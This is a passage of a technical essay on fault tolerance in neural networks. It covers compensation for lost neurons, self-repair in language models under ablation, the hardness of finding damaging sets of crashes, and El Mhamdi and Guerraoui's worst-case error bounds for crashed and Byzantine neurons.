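The neurons in A, B and C cannot compensate for one another. Each receives only the network's input, so its output is the same whether or not the others are working. A surviving neuron can compensate only if its input depends on the neuron that failed, either because the two are connected or because the survivor is in a later layer.

Barrett, Denève and Machens (2016), in *Optimal compensation for neuron loss*, designed spiking networks with such connections to explain how brains withstand the death of neurons. In their simplest case, the firing rates of two neurons add up to the signal they represent. To represent 300, each fires at 150 spikes per second. If one dies, the total falls to 150, and the other must double its rate to restore it.

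In this two-neuron design, the surviving neuron compensates automatically for the loss of the other because each neuron normally inhibits the other. The input signal pushes up the voltage of both neurons, and every spike pushes both voltages back down. Each neuron's voltage therefore tracks the gap between the signal and the network's current estimate of it, and a neuron spikes when the gap is large enough that a spike would reduce the error. When one neuron dies, its inhibition disappears, so the other reaches its threshold and spikes twice as often.

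The design minimises a combination of error and cost:

E = (x − x̂)² + β·C(r)

Here x is the signal, x̂ is the estimate that the rest of the system reads from the firing rates r, C(r) is the cost of those rates, and β sets how much the cost matters. For two neurons, Barrett and colleagues use the cost r₁² + r₂², which is lowest when both fire equally. The intact network therefore shares the work as A does, and after a loss, the surviving neurons settle at the best rates they can achieve. Both happen through the network's normal activity, without changing any connection.

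In a network of 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory neurons, Barrett and colleagues silenced 75% of the excitatory neurons and later 75% of the inhibitory ones. The network's estimate stayed accurate without any change to the weights used to read it. If network A worked this way, the crash of one neuron would raise each remaining neuron's contribution from 1/100 to 1/99, and the output would remain 1.

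Compensation fails beyond a limit that Barrett and colleagues call the recovery boundary. They showed this with a network of 32 neurons that represented two signals, each of which varied between positive and negative values. The network withstood the loss of a selected 25% of its neurons, but a loss of 50% left none that could push its estimate of one signal below zero. The surviving neurons could not compensate because a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, so the estimate failed whenever that signal was negative. The network could withstand much larger losses when neurons died at random, because random losses rarely remove every neuron that pushes an estimate in a particular direction.

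Compensation also weakened when Barrett and colleagues capped firing rates. In A, for instance, neurons that could at most double their contributions could make up for 50 losses but not 51. A limit on a neuron's output can hide errors in its inputs, as in Piuri's analysis, but it also restricts how much the neuron can compensate.

Barrett and colleagues derived the connections in these networks from the formula above rather than training the networks on examples, so the results show what compensation can achieve when a designer builds it in.

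### Self-repair in language models

Trained language models also compensate for lost parts, but less completely. Most are transformers, which keep a running total, stored as a long list of numbers, for every token of the text. Each layer uses these totals to compute a result, which it adds to them. Attention layers, which consist of several units called heads, bring in information from earlier tokens. MLP layers are ordinary layers of neurons. At the end, the model converts the total into a score for every possible next token.

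Since the total is a sum, each component contributes directly to a score, much as each neuron contributes w_i·y_i(X) in the simple networks. If the other components did not react, ablating one would lower the score by its direct contribution. If a component contributes 1 directly but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.3, self-repair has restored the other 0.7.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. For each of 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport a named person plays, they ablated one layer at a time and recorded how the later layers' contributions to the leading token changed. They ablated a layer by replacing its output with the output it had produced for other prompts, rather than setting it to zero.

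Removing an attention layer often caused a later attention layer to contribute more. This is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also contributed to the repair by lowering it less after the ablation. The attention layers did more of the repair for losses early in the network, and the MLP layers did nearly all of it for losses at layer 23.

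Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23, a linear fit between the lost contribution and the compensation explained 92% of the variance across prompts, which means the compensation was predictable, not that it was 92% complete. At every layer past the thirteenth, the compensation was smaller than the loss, so the ablations still did some harm.

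Wang and colleagues had earlier found similar behaviour in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, and suspected that dropout had caused it. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, which could favour weights that provide backups. The model that McGrath and colleagues tested was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair. They conjecture that training might sometimes break a component by accident, with the same effect as dropout.

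In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads, a less drastic intervention than removing a whole layer. They tested several families of models on ordinary text instead of factual prompts, using a million tokens for most of the smaller models. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers, but it was partial on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so the model scored the correct token higher without the head. For some heads, the size of the direct contribution barely predicted the effect of ablation.

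Part of the repair comes from a routine step called layer normalisation. Before computing the scores, the model divides the running total by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it,

change in score = (S/S′ − 1)·(original score) − (S/S′)·(lost contribution)

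If a token's original score is 15 and the lost contribution is 0.5, a 2% fall in the divisor adds back about 0.3, so the score falls by only about 0.2. Small changes in the divisor can therefore repair much of a loss. But rescaling multiplies the scores of all tokens by nearly the same factor, so it can hardly change their order. If losing the head has pushed the right token into second place, rescaling will not bring it back to first.

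Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution, averaged over many layers. They treat this figure as a rough indication, and elsewhere they describe it as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity. They think at least this part of self-repair is a side effect of ablation, which puts the model into states that no input would produce. That matters to researchers who use ablation to learn how an intact model works. It makes little difference to fault tolerance, because a real crash also puts the network into an abnormal state, and the repair helps whatever its origin. In the one head they examined this way, rescaling was most consistent when they set the output to zero, as a crash would.

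Another part of the repair came from small groups of neurons in the last MLP layer. In Llama-7B, where this layer has 11,008 neurons, the most helpful neuron alone often restored at least 10% of what one removed attention head had contributed, but which neuron was most helpful varied by prompt. In Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

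Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that self-repair exists because each layer corrects the errors left in the running total, which serves as a draft of the answer. If one head fails to perform its function, the error remains, and a later head that can perform the same function corrects it. This hypothesis is supported by their finding that some heads contributed less when the researchers added the head's own output to its input, as if the correction had already been made. However, they note as evidence against it that some heads with very basic functions, such as looking up the previous token, don't seem to have replacements.

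### Counterweights

The late MLP layers that suppress the leading token resemble the negative neurons in C, except that their output depends on the components they counteract. If each negative neuron in C received its input from a positive neuron and stopped when that neuron stopped, the crash of a positive neuron would change the output by 0.02 instead of 5.02. The crash of a negative neuron would still change it by 5.00. This dependence therefore protects a network against losing the earlier component, but not against losing the one that counteracts it.

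Such opposition is common in intact language models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the running total in seven model families. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists of numbers that point the same way, 0 for unrelated lists and −1 for exact opposites. In five families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the similarity between neighbouring layers' additions averaged about −0.2, so each layer partly cancelled what the previous one had added. This pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger as training continued. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed to match, so these models are more like the modified C than the original.

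Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that such counterweights explain self-repair in general. On their account, a counterweight opposes some component all the time, and ablating that component removes the opposition without switching anything on.

An ordinary ablation can't test this because it compares only two states, with and without the component, so Ahmad and colleagues changed a signal gradually. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried much of the verdict. Setting these neurons to the values they take for the opposite answer removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer. (So even a network with billions of parameters can depend heavily on one or two neurons for a particular task, as B does.) They then moved the neurons' signal, λ, in steps from 1 (its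 normal value) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (its value for the opposite answer), and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the verdict.

If a component switched on only after a failure, its contribution should stay level at first and then rise. Instead, most contributions followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γ·λ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is a fixed slope. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, which contributes more as the signal weakens. Of the 81 components, 68 had a clearly nonzero slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the contributions at values in between fairly well.

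This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least on this task. It is less clear whether the result generalises, because Ahmad and colleagues studied one kind of question with a one-word answer and chose components whose weights had a visible link to words about truth. The straight line also holds only between 1 and −1, and setting a neuron's output to zero can push the signal outside that range.

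They attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation to rescaling, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two results may not conflict, because removing a head tends to shrink the running total, but replacing a signal with its opposite does not necessarily do so.

### Backups that look idle

A neuron that appears idle may compensate when another neuron fails. Suppose one of B's 99 idle neurons outputs 0 while the main neuron works and 1 when the main neuron stops. Removing either neuron alone leaves the network's output unchanged, but removing both reduces it to 0. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that measuring one component at a time in an intact network can fail to distinguish such a backup from a component with no function.

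In a well-known test, GPT-2 small has to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads contribute heavily to predicting "Mary", and eight others can act as backups. In the intact model, the right name scored 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Ablating the three main heads reduced this lead only to 2.29, while the combined contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The backups were therefore already contributing before the loss, which fits a gradual response better than a sudden one.

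To check that the backups caused the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads and held the backups at their original outputs. The lead fell by a further 0.57, about half the amount by which the backups' contribution had risen, so other components may have compensated in turn.

The backups' response also depended on which heads were lost, not just on the amount of damage. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose loss did about as much harm, the same backups did not respond. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for an image model, in which compensation depended on what the removed part had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

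Gong and colleagues found that ablating the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from ablating each group separately. Adding the separate results would therefore have underestimated the combined damage by almost half.

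## Why tolerable failures cannot be read off from network size

If a network of N neurons tolerates k crashes in the worst case, removing any k of its neurons leaves a network of N − k neurons with an error of at most ε. No network with fewer than N_min(ε) neurons can achieve that error, so k is at most N − N_min(ε), the number of spare neurons. Having spare neurons doesn't guarantee any worst-case tolerance, however, since the network in which one neuron does all the computation has 99 spare neurons and tolerates no crash.

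### The spare neurons and the margin are both unknown

Even the upper limit on tolerable failures cannot be determined, because finding N_min(ε) requires knowing the target function. Pruning gives only an upper bound on N_min(ε), so a network may have more spare neurons than pruning removes.

The accuracy margin, ε − ε', raises a similar problem. ε' is the intact network's largest error over all inputs, but any test covers only some of them. The largest error in a test may be well below ε', so the measured margin tends to be too large. Suppose the allowed error, ε, is 0.05 and the largest error in testing is 0.01. If each crash can add 0.01 to the error, the network appears to tolerate four crashes. But if the error on an untested input is 0.045, the true margin is at most 0.005, which is too small for even one crash.

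In experiments with randomly generated networks, El Mhamdi and colleagues avoided the problem by treating each intact network as its own target. This makes ε' zero, so the error after a crash is the change in the output, which can be measured without knowing the target function. But for a network with a real task, that change is only part of the error, and a guarantee must also allow for ε'.

### Too many cases to test

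Measuring the change for every possible set of crashes takes a very large number of runs. El Mhamdi and colleagues did it for a network of 48 neurons that recognised handwritten digits, with up to five neurons crashed at a time. They ran each of the roughly 1.9 million sets on 60,000 images, which made about 10^11 runs and took about two months at 50 microseconds per run. They estimated that 100 processors could test all sets of six in about four days and all sets of seven in a month, but would need more than four months for sets of eight.

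Their imagined satellite chip could lose 50 of its 150 neurons in 2 × 10^40 ways. At the same speed, testing all of them on a single input would take about 10^36 seconds, more than 10^18 times the age of the universe.

A problem with a huge number of cases can still be easy. In a network with one hidden layer and a plain sum as its output, crashes change the output by the sum of the lost contributions. For a given input, the worst 50 neurons to lose are either the 50 with the highest contributions or the 50 with the lowest. Ranking the 150 contributions finds them almost instantly, without trying any other set. This works because a neuron's contribution doesn't depend on which others have crashed, whereas in networks with more layers it often does.

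### No fast method works for every network

In 2019, El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that estimating how much neuron crashes change a network's output is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for all NP-complete problems. Their Proposition 1 applies to networks with smooth activation functions and a fixed number of layers, where each neuron crashes independently with a given probability. If Δ is the resulting change in the output, it is NP-hard to estimate the average of Δ, Δ² or any higher power, even if the estimate may be wrong by a constant amount or a constant factor.

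The proof, in the paper's supplement, uses the Subset Sum problem, the problem of deciding whether some of the integers in a list of M integers add up to zero. In the list 5, −8, 3 and 11, for example, the first three do. The integers become the inputs of a small network in which only the inputs can crash. A crash replaces an integer with 0, so each pattern of crashes selects the subset of integers that survive.

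One hidden neuron receives the sum of the surviving integers, and another receives the same sum with its sign reversed. Each outputs 1 if its total is zero or more, and 0 if it is a negative integer. A neuron in the next layer outputs 1 only if both do, which happens only when the sum is zero.

If the whole list adds up to zero, the problem is solved. Otherwise the intact network outputs 0, and the average of Δ is the probability that the surviving integers add up to zero. Their sum is always zero when every input crashes, which happens with probability p^M if each input crashes with probability p. (The supplement overlooks this case, and its activation function gives 1/2 at zero where the proof needs 1, but both errors are easy to fix.) If some nonempty subset also adds up to zero, the average is at least p^(M−1), provided that p is at most 1/2. With p = 1%, that is at least 100 times p^M,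 so an estimate within a factor of five is enough to determine whether such a subset exists.

The same network shows that worst-case tolerance is hard to determine. Some set of k crashes can change its output exactly when some M − k of the integers add up to zero. A fast method for checking whether such a set exists, even for one given input, would therefore solve Subset Sum in at most M − 1 uses.

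A worst-case result doesn't make every practical case hard, as *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) notes of Blum and Rivest's theorem. El-Mhamdi and colleagues write that an exact assessment would take about 2^n runs for n neurons, but that is the number needed to try every crash pattern, and NP-hardness doesn't rule out faster methods for particular networks. They then derive estimates for smooth networks with rare crashes.

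The proof also depends on unusually large numbers. Subset Sum is hard only when the integers are very long, because a table of all reachable sums solves it quickly for short ones. To show that allowing a constant error doesn't make the problem easier, the proof multiplies the output by a factor proportional to 1/p^M, which is around 10^200 for 100 inputs and p = 1%. But if the output must stay between 0 and 1, fewer than 20,000 random crash patterns are enough to estimate the average size of the change on a given input to within 0.01, with 95% confidence, however large the network is.

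However, simple weights don't make every such problem easy. In *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, Sharma and Srivastava (2020) proved that finding "vital" neurons, those whose deactivation eliminates a circuit's behaviour, is PSPACE-hard. This makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem and probably harder, even when the weights come from a small fixed set and each neuron has few connections. But the proof relies on circuits that are hard even to simulate, whereas computing the output of a feed-forward network takes one quick pass.

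*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) analyses questions about which parts of a network produce a behaviour. One question, close to worst-case tolerance, is whether the behaviour survives the ablation of any set of components below a given size. Adolfi and colleagues found that many of the questions are NP-hard and hard even to approximate, while some can be solved quickly.

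### Losses that do not add up

Dangerous sets of crashes are much harder to find because the effects of losing individual neurons do not always add up to the effect of losing them together. Gong and colleagues showed this for a neuron with a backup, and it is true even for a simple pair of duplicates. Suppose two neurons each send 1 to an output neuron that outputs 1 whenever its total input is at least 1. Either duplicate can crash alone without changing the output, but if both crash, the output falls from 1 to 0.

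*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that methods can also miss backups if they remove components one at a time and keep each removal that does no harm. If two components are duplicates, such a method removes whichever it tests first and then keeps the other, because losing both would do harm.

Losses can also offset each other, as the crashes of a positive and a negative neuron did in network C. As a result, a network can tolerate every loss of two neurons but not every loss of one. For example, suppose three neurons contribute 0.15, −0.05 and −0.05 to a plain sum, which may change by at most 0.1. Any two crashes change the output by exactly 0.1, but a crash of the first neuron alone changes it by 0.15. Passing a test with many crashes therefore doesn't guarantee that the network can withstand fewer.

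*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) accounts for interactions between neurons by adapting the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. The network starts with all its neurons switched off, and they are switched on one at a time, without retraining. A neuron's Shapley value is how much it improves performance when it is switched on, averaged over all possible orders. If two neurons are duplicates and either is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1, each comes before the other in half of the orders and adds nothing in the other half, so its value is 1/2. Removing only one of them from the intact network would not change the output, so that test would give it a score of 0.

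But a Shapley value is one number per neuron, and very different arrangements can produce the same number:

| How two neurons produce an output of 1 | Loss if one crashes | Loss if both crash | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Each adds half | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Shapley values are still useful for finding sets of neurons whose loss does serious damage. Computing them exactly would require testing every subset, so Ghorbani and Zou sampled random orders and concentrated on the neurons that might rank near the top. They applied the method to Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters. They removed filters by fixing each one's output at its average value, which usually does less damage than a crash. Removing the 10 filters with the highest values reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20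 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. A search like this can prove that a network does not tolerate a certain number of losses, but if it finds no damaging set, it may have missed one.

### What random tests can establish

Random testing can easily miss such a set. In Inception-v3, a random choice of 20 filters has only about a 2% chance of including even one of the top 20 and roughly a 1 in 10^66 chance of including all of them.

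Suppose a tester crashes 3,000 random sets of 50 neurons in the satellite chip and the chip passes every time. If crashing a share q of all such sets would make the chip fail, the chance of 3,000 passes would be (1 − q)^3000. This falls to 5% when q is about 0.1%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the sets are bad. But there are 2 × 10^40 possible sets, so as many as 2 × 10^37 could be bad. If only one set were bad, the tester would have to test about 95% of all the sets at random to have a 95% chance of finding it.

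The result is valuable if neurons really do fail at random. A chip that loses 50 neurons then has at most about a 0.1% chance of failing, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the chip's size or design. Showing with the same confidence that the chance is below one in a million takes more tests, about three million without a failure.

The same result can be badly misleading about the worst case. Suppose the chip relies on a group of ten duplicate neurons and works as long as at least one of them does. A random loss of 50 neurons destroys all ten about once in 114,000 trials, so the chip has a 97% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. But someone who knew which neurons to attack could disable it by crashing those ten, so its worst-case tolerance is nine crashes.

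The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the failures that will occur, so if failures cluster, the tester has to crash neurons in clusters too. Passing a test shows only that the network tolerates the loss of that set of neurons on the inputs tested. Trying each set on one random input lets the tester bound the share of set-input pairs that fail, but not the share of sets that fail on at least one input.

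### Proofs instead of samples

Verification software can remove part of the uncertainty about inputs. A verifier tries to prove that no input in a given region produces a forbidden output, without checking each one. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) apply this method to ablation by connecting an intact network and a damaged copy to the same input. The verifier must then prove that the two outputs differ by at most a chosen amount throughout the region.

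To find the small part of a network that produces a behaviour, they remove neurons or filters one at a time and keep each removal that passes the check. They compared the verifier with an ordinary check on sample inputs, setting the removed parts to zero in both cases. On four image datasets, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the reduced networks that passed the ordinary check stayed within the limit throughout the regions around the samples (19.2% for handwritten digits). For the digits, the verified networks kept about 16 neurons on average and took about ten minutes each to find, while the others kept about 13 and took a third of a second.

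This is strong evidence that a network can pass a test on sample inputs and still exceed the allowed error on nearby inputs. However, the proofs cover only small regions around known inputs, and each applies to only one set of removed parts.

Hadad and colleagues also prove that a single check can sometimes cover many sets. Suppose failed parts may send any values they could produce on some input in a region, rather than going silent. This resembles a Byzantine failure with limited values. A working part also sends one of these values, so a network that tolerates the failure of a set also tolerates the failure of any subset, provided that any combination of permitted values is itself permitted. A proof for one set of 50 neurons then covers all of its roughly 10^15 subsets. This does not hold for crashes in general, as the three-neuron example shows.

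Hadad and colleagues searched small image classifiers for sets of up to three components whose failure breaks the network's behaviour. They acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models. A chip of 150 neurons has about 560,000 sets of up to three neurons, so at one second per proof a full search would take about a week. At the same rate, checking every set of ten would take 37 million years. A worst-case guarantee for 50 crashes therefore needs a calculation that covers all the sets at once.

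## Bounds for the worst choice of failed neurons

A calculation can cover every set of k crashes if it assumes that each crash does as much damage as any crash in that layer could. The result then depends on how many neurons fail in each layer, not on which ones. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui base their 2017 theorems on this idea. Their formulas use only the weights, the layer sizes and a few constants, so a guarantee for 50 crashes takes no longer to compute than one for a single crash.

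### Crashes in a single layer

Theorem 1 deals with a network that has one hidden layer, whose neurons output values between 0 and 1. The network's output is the plain sum of the contributions w_i·y_i(X), and its error is at most ε' when it is intact. Suppose that N_fail neurons crash, and let F_fail(X) be the output of the damaged network. The proof has four steps:

1. The damaged network's error is at most the intact network's error plus the change that the crashes cause: |F(X) − F_fail(X)| ≤ |F(X) − F_neu(X)| + |F_neu(X) − F_fail(X)|.
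2. The intact network's error, |F(X) − F_neu(X)|, is at most ε' by definition.
3. The crashes delete N_fail terms from the sum, so the change they cause is the total of the deleted terms. Its size is at most the sum of |w_i|·y_i(X) over the crashed neurons, and it is smaller if positive and negative terms cancel.
4. Let w_m be the largest absolute value of any output weight. Since no neuron outputs more than 1, each deleted term is at most w_m, and all of them together are at most N_fail·w_m.

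The damaged network's error is therefore at most ε' + N_fail·w_m, which stays within ε whenever

N_fail ≤ (ε − ε') / w_m

If the allowed error is 0.10, the intact network's error is at most 0.04 and the largest weight is 0.01, the network tolerates (0.10 − 0.04)/0.01 = 6 crashes. Whenever the theorem guarantees that a network tolerates some number of crashes, it also guarantees that the network tolerates any smaller number.

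El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's formula relates the number of failures a network tolerates to the accuracy margin and the largest weight. It doesn't include the number of spare neurons, N − N_min(ε), although they claim to be the first to establish the exact relation between over-provisioning and the number of tolerated failures. Adding 1,000 neurons with outgoing weights of zero would increase the number of spare neurons by 1,000 but leave the bound at six. The number of spare neurons is still an upper limit, as the previous section showed, so a network of 100 neurons with these values tolerates at least 6 and at most 100 − N_min(0.10) failures in the worst case. Using the theorem also requires a reliable value for ε', which is hard to get when the target function is unknown.

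### What "tight" means

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui call this bound tight. Their proof assumes that, for some input, the intact network's error is at its maximum and the crashes push the output further in the same direction. It also assumes that the failed neurons all have the largest weight, with the same sign, and all output nearly 1 on that input.

Some networks do have one. Suppose 96 neurons with outgoing weights of 0.01 all output 1 on an input where the target is also 1. The network outputs 0.96, so its error is 0.04. Six crashes lower the output to 0.90 and bring the error to exactly 0.10, and a seventh crash takes it past the limit. (Sigmoid neurons can come as close to this case as one likes, but they never quite output 1.)

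Other networks tolerate far more crashes than the theorem guarantees. For example, a network might have 100 neurons, each with a weight of 0.01, and an output that is always exactly 0.10 above the target. If the allowed error ε is also 0.10, the margin is zero, and the theorem does not guarantee that the network tolerates even one crash. But each crash lowers the output by at most 0.01, so the network can lose any 20 neurons and still be at most 0.10 below the target. The bound is therefore sufficient but not necessary. It is tight only in the sense that no formula based on ε − ε' and w_m alone could guarantee more for every network.

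Adding up the largest weights often gives a better bound than Theorem 1, which treats every neuron as if it had the largest weight. Suppose one neuron has a weight of 0.05, another 99 have weights of 0.001, and the margin is 0.06. Theorem 1 guarantees that the network tolerates one crash. The 11 largest weights add up to 0.05 + 10 × 0.001 = 0.06, which guarantees that it tolerates 11. This bound comes from stopping the proof at its third step. It is just as safe and needs only a sorted list of weights.

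### More neurons, but the same fraction

Replicating neurons raises the number of crashes that a network is guaranteed to tolerate. If a designer replaces every neuron in the first example with five copies and divides the outgoing weights by five, the network computes the same function with the same ε'. The largest weight falls from 0.01 to 0.002, so the bound rises from 6 to 0.06/0.002 = 30. If the original network had 100 neurons, the guarantee goes from 6 of 100 neurons to 30 of 500, which is still 6%.

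Replication therefore protects a network from a fixed number of failures, such as ten neurons disabled by an attacker, but this bound shows no benefit when the network loses a fixed share of its neurons.

A better bound could not remove this limitation, because one-layer networks can lose only a limited share of their neurons. Suppose that the target reaches 1 on some input, with an allowed error of 0.10 and an intact error of at most 0.04. On that input, the intact output is at most 1.04, and the damaged output must be at least 0.90. If the neurons that contribute most crash, their average contribution is at least the average over all neurons, so losing 10% of the neurons removes at least 10% of the output. The network can therefore lose at most 1 − 0.90/1.04, or about 13%, of its neurons in the worst case, however many it has. This holds for every network of this form, including those with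 negative weights.

### Errors that pass through several layers

In a deeper network, a crashed neuron disturbs the neurons in the next layer, and they pass the disturbance on. How much it can grow depends partly on the activation function's Lipschitz constant, K, which is the largest factor by which the function can multiply a change in its input. K is 1/4 for the sigmoid (the slope of the curve at zero) and 1 for ReLU.

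Consider one crash in a layer whose neurons output at most 1. It changes the total input of every neuron in the next layer by at most the largest weight between the two layers. The activation function multiplies that change by at most K. A neuron one layer further on receives a changed value from every working neuron before it, and in the worst case all these changes add up. The same thing happens at each layer until the output, which is a plain sum with no activation function. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui add up these worst cases for all the failures in a network with L hidden layers and call the result forward error propagation, or Fep:

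Fep = C · Σ_{l=1…L} [ f_l · K^(L−l) · w_m^(L+1) · Π_{j=l+1…L} (N_j − f_j) · w_m^(j) ]

| Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | The most that a failed neuron's output can differ from its correct value (1 for a crash, if outputs lie between 0 and 1) |
| f_l | The number of failed neurons in layer l |
| K^(L−l) | One factor of K for each hidden layer after layer l |
| N_j − f_j | The number of working neurons in a later layer j, which pass the error on |
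| w_m^(j) | The largest absolute weight on any connection into layer j |
| w_m^(L+1) | The largest absolute weight on any connection into the output |

The formula subtracts f_j because a failed neuron in layer j no longer responds to errors from earlier layers, and the sum already includes a term for its own failure. With a single hidden layer, Fep reduces to C·f_1·w_m, the quantity in Theorem 1.

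Theorem 2 bounds the change in the output by Fep, so by Theorem 3 the network tolerates the failures if Fep is at most ε − ε'. The conference paper requires strict inequality, but the technical report by El Mhamdi and Guerraoui allows equality, which the proof supports. The guarantee is for a given number of failures in each layer, such as three in layer 1 and ten in layer 2. It cannot be stated as a single total for the whole network, because failures in different layers can do very different amounts of damage.

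As an example, take three layers of 100 sigmoid neurons, with K = 1/4 and every maximum weight equal to 0.1.

| Layer of the crash | Calculation | Largest possible change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | (1/4 × 100 × 0.1) × 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | (1/4 × 100 × 0.1)² × 0.1 | 0.625 |

Each later layer multiplies the limit by K·N·w_m, which is 2.5 here. With one crash in every layer, the limit is 0.96, slightly less than the sum of the three figures, because only 99 neurons in each later layer pass the error on. If the target function lies between 0 and 1, a limit of 0.96 guarantees almost nothing.

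El Mhamdi and Guerraoui write that the effect of a failure increases exponentially with its distance from the output, but this is true of the formula only if K·N·w_m is greater than 1. If the weights between the hidden layers were at most 0.02, each layer would halve the limit, so the limit would be smallest for crashes in layer 1. With a maximum of 0.04, the limit would be the same for crashes in all three layers.

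They also suggest choosing an activation function with a low K, although this slows learning. It helps only if training doesn't compensate with larger weights, because K always appears in the formula together with a weight. For example, making every sigmoid half as steep and doubling the weights and biases that feed it gives the same network with the same Fep. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use this equivalence to set K to 1 throughout their later theory.

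The same reasoning covers smaller faults. Cutting one connection into layer 3 of the example changes one neuron's total by at most 0.1, that neuron's output by at most 0.025, and the network's output by at most 0.0025. A crash in layer 2 cuts 100 such connections, so its limit is 100 times as large. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also apply the method to low-precision hardware, where every neuron's output is slightly wrong. If all 100 neurons in a layer are off by 0.001, the limit on the change in the network's output is a tenth of the limit for a single crash in that layer. They also treat slow neurons as crashed ones. If the network can tolerate losing five neurons in a layer, the next layer can start computing before the last five signals arrive.

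### How far the limit lies above the likely damage

Fep assumes that all the changes reaching a neuron have the same sign. Trained networks have both positive and negative weights, so many of the changes cancel. If the signs in the three-layer example were random, the sum of 100 changes would typically be about 10 times as large as one of them, rather than 100 times. A crash in layer 1 would then typically change the output by about 0.006, even if every later neuron were at the steepest point of its curve. The limit of 0.625 is 100 times as large, and each further layer of this kind would multiply that ratio by ten.

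El-Mhamdi and colleagues objected to worst-case bounds for this reason in 2019. The bound they criticise multiplies the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weights can multiply the length of an input vector. They describe this bound as equal to the 2017 bound, but it can be larger or smaller. If all the weights in the three-layer example are 0.1, the spectral bound for a crash in layer 1 is 6.25, ten times Fep. If the weights' signs are random, each layer's norm falls from 10 to about 2, and the bound falls to about 0.25. The spectral bound partly accounts for cancellation, but it is still far above the typical change of 0.006.

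A large Fep therefore doesn't show that a network is fragile. It can only fail to show that the network is safe.

### Neurons that send wrong values

A Byzantine neuron can do more harm than a crashed one because it can send a value that no working neuron would. If a neuron in the last hidden layer has an outgoing weight w and sends v instead of its correct output y, the network's output changes by w·(v − y). Suppose w is 0.001 and the allowed error is 0.10. A value of v just over 201 then moves the output by more than 0.20, the full width of the permitted range, so the output leaves that range wherever in it it started. A smaller weight requires a larger v, so if v has no limit, no network tolerates even one Byzantine neuron, however many spare neurons it has.

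This argument holds only for a failure in the last hidden layer. If a neuron fails in an earlier layer, the sigmoid neurons after it limit the damage, because their outputs stay between 0 and 1 whatever they receive. But worst-case tolerance has to allow for failures in any layer.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui therefore assume that no connection can carry a signal larger than C in absolute value. They justify this by the limited capacity of biological synapses. Under this assumption, they apply Theorem 3 to Byzantine neurons, using the same C in the formula for Fep.

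Their proof contains a slip here. It treats C as the largest possible difference between the faulty value and the correct one, but a neuron that sends −C instead of 1 is wrong by C + 1. Suppose that 100 neurons each have an outgoing weight of 0.01 and the margin is 0.05. If faulty neurons can send anything from −1 to 1, the formula with C = 1 permits five faulty neurons. But five neurons that send −1 instead of 1 lower the output by 0.10, twice the margin. Replacing C with C + 1 repairs the theorem for neurons whose correct outputs lie between 0 and 1, and reduces the number of faulty neurons permitted in this example from five to two. The original formula is correct for crashes, since a crashed neuron sends 0 and is therefore wrong by at most 1.

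Whether signals have a useful limit depends on the hardware and the activation function. In a standard 32-bit floating-point number, flipping a single bit can turn a weight of 0.01 into about 3 × 10^36. A ReLU neuron with that weight may output a similarly large value, while a sigmoid neuron would still output at most 1.

Experiments with flipped bits agree with this reasoning. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) tested networks that assign a category to each pixel of an image, and counted a failure if even one pixel's category changed. The average failure rate per parameter was 4.21% with ReLU, 2.55% with sigmoids and 2.30% with "hard" sigmoids, which approximate the curve with straight lines. In *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026), ReLU networks were the first to fail as faults increased, and networks with step functions lasted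 longest. In the same tests, robustness fell steadily as the number of layers rose from one to six, as expected if errors grow from layer to layer. However, both papers tested damage to stored parameters rather than whole neurons, and the faults were not worst-case.

### Building a network to order

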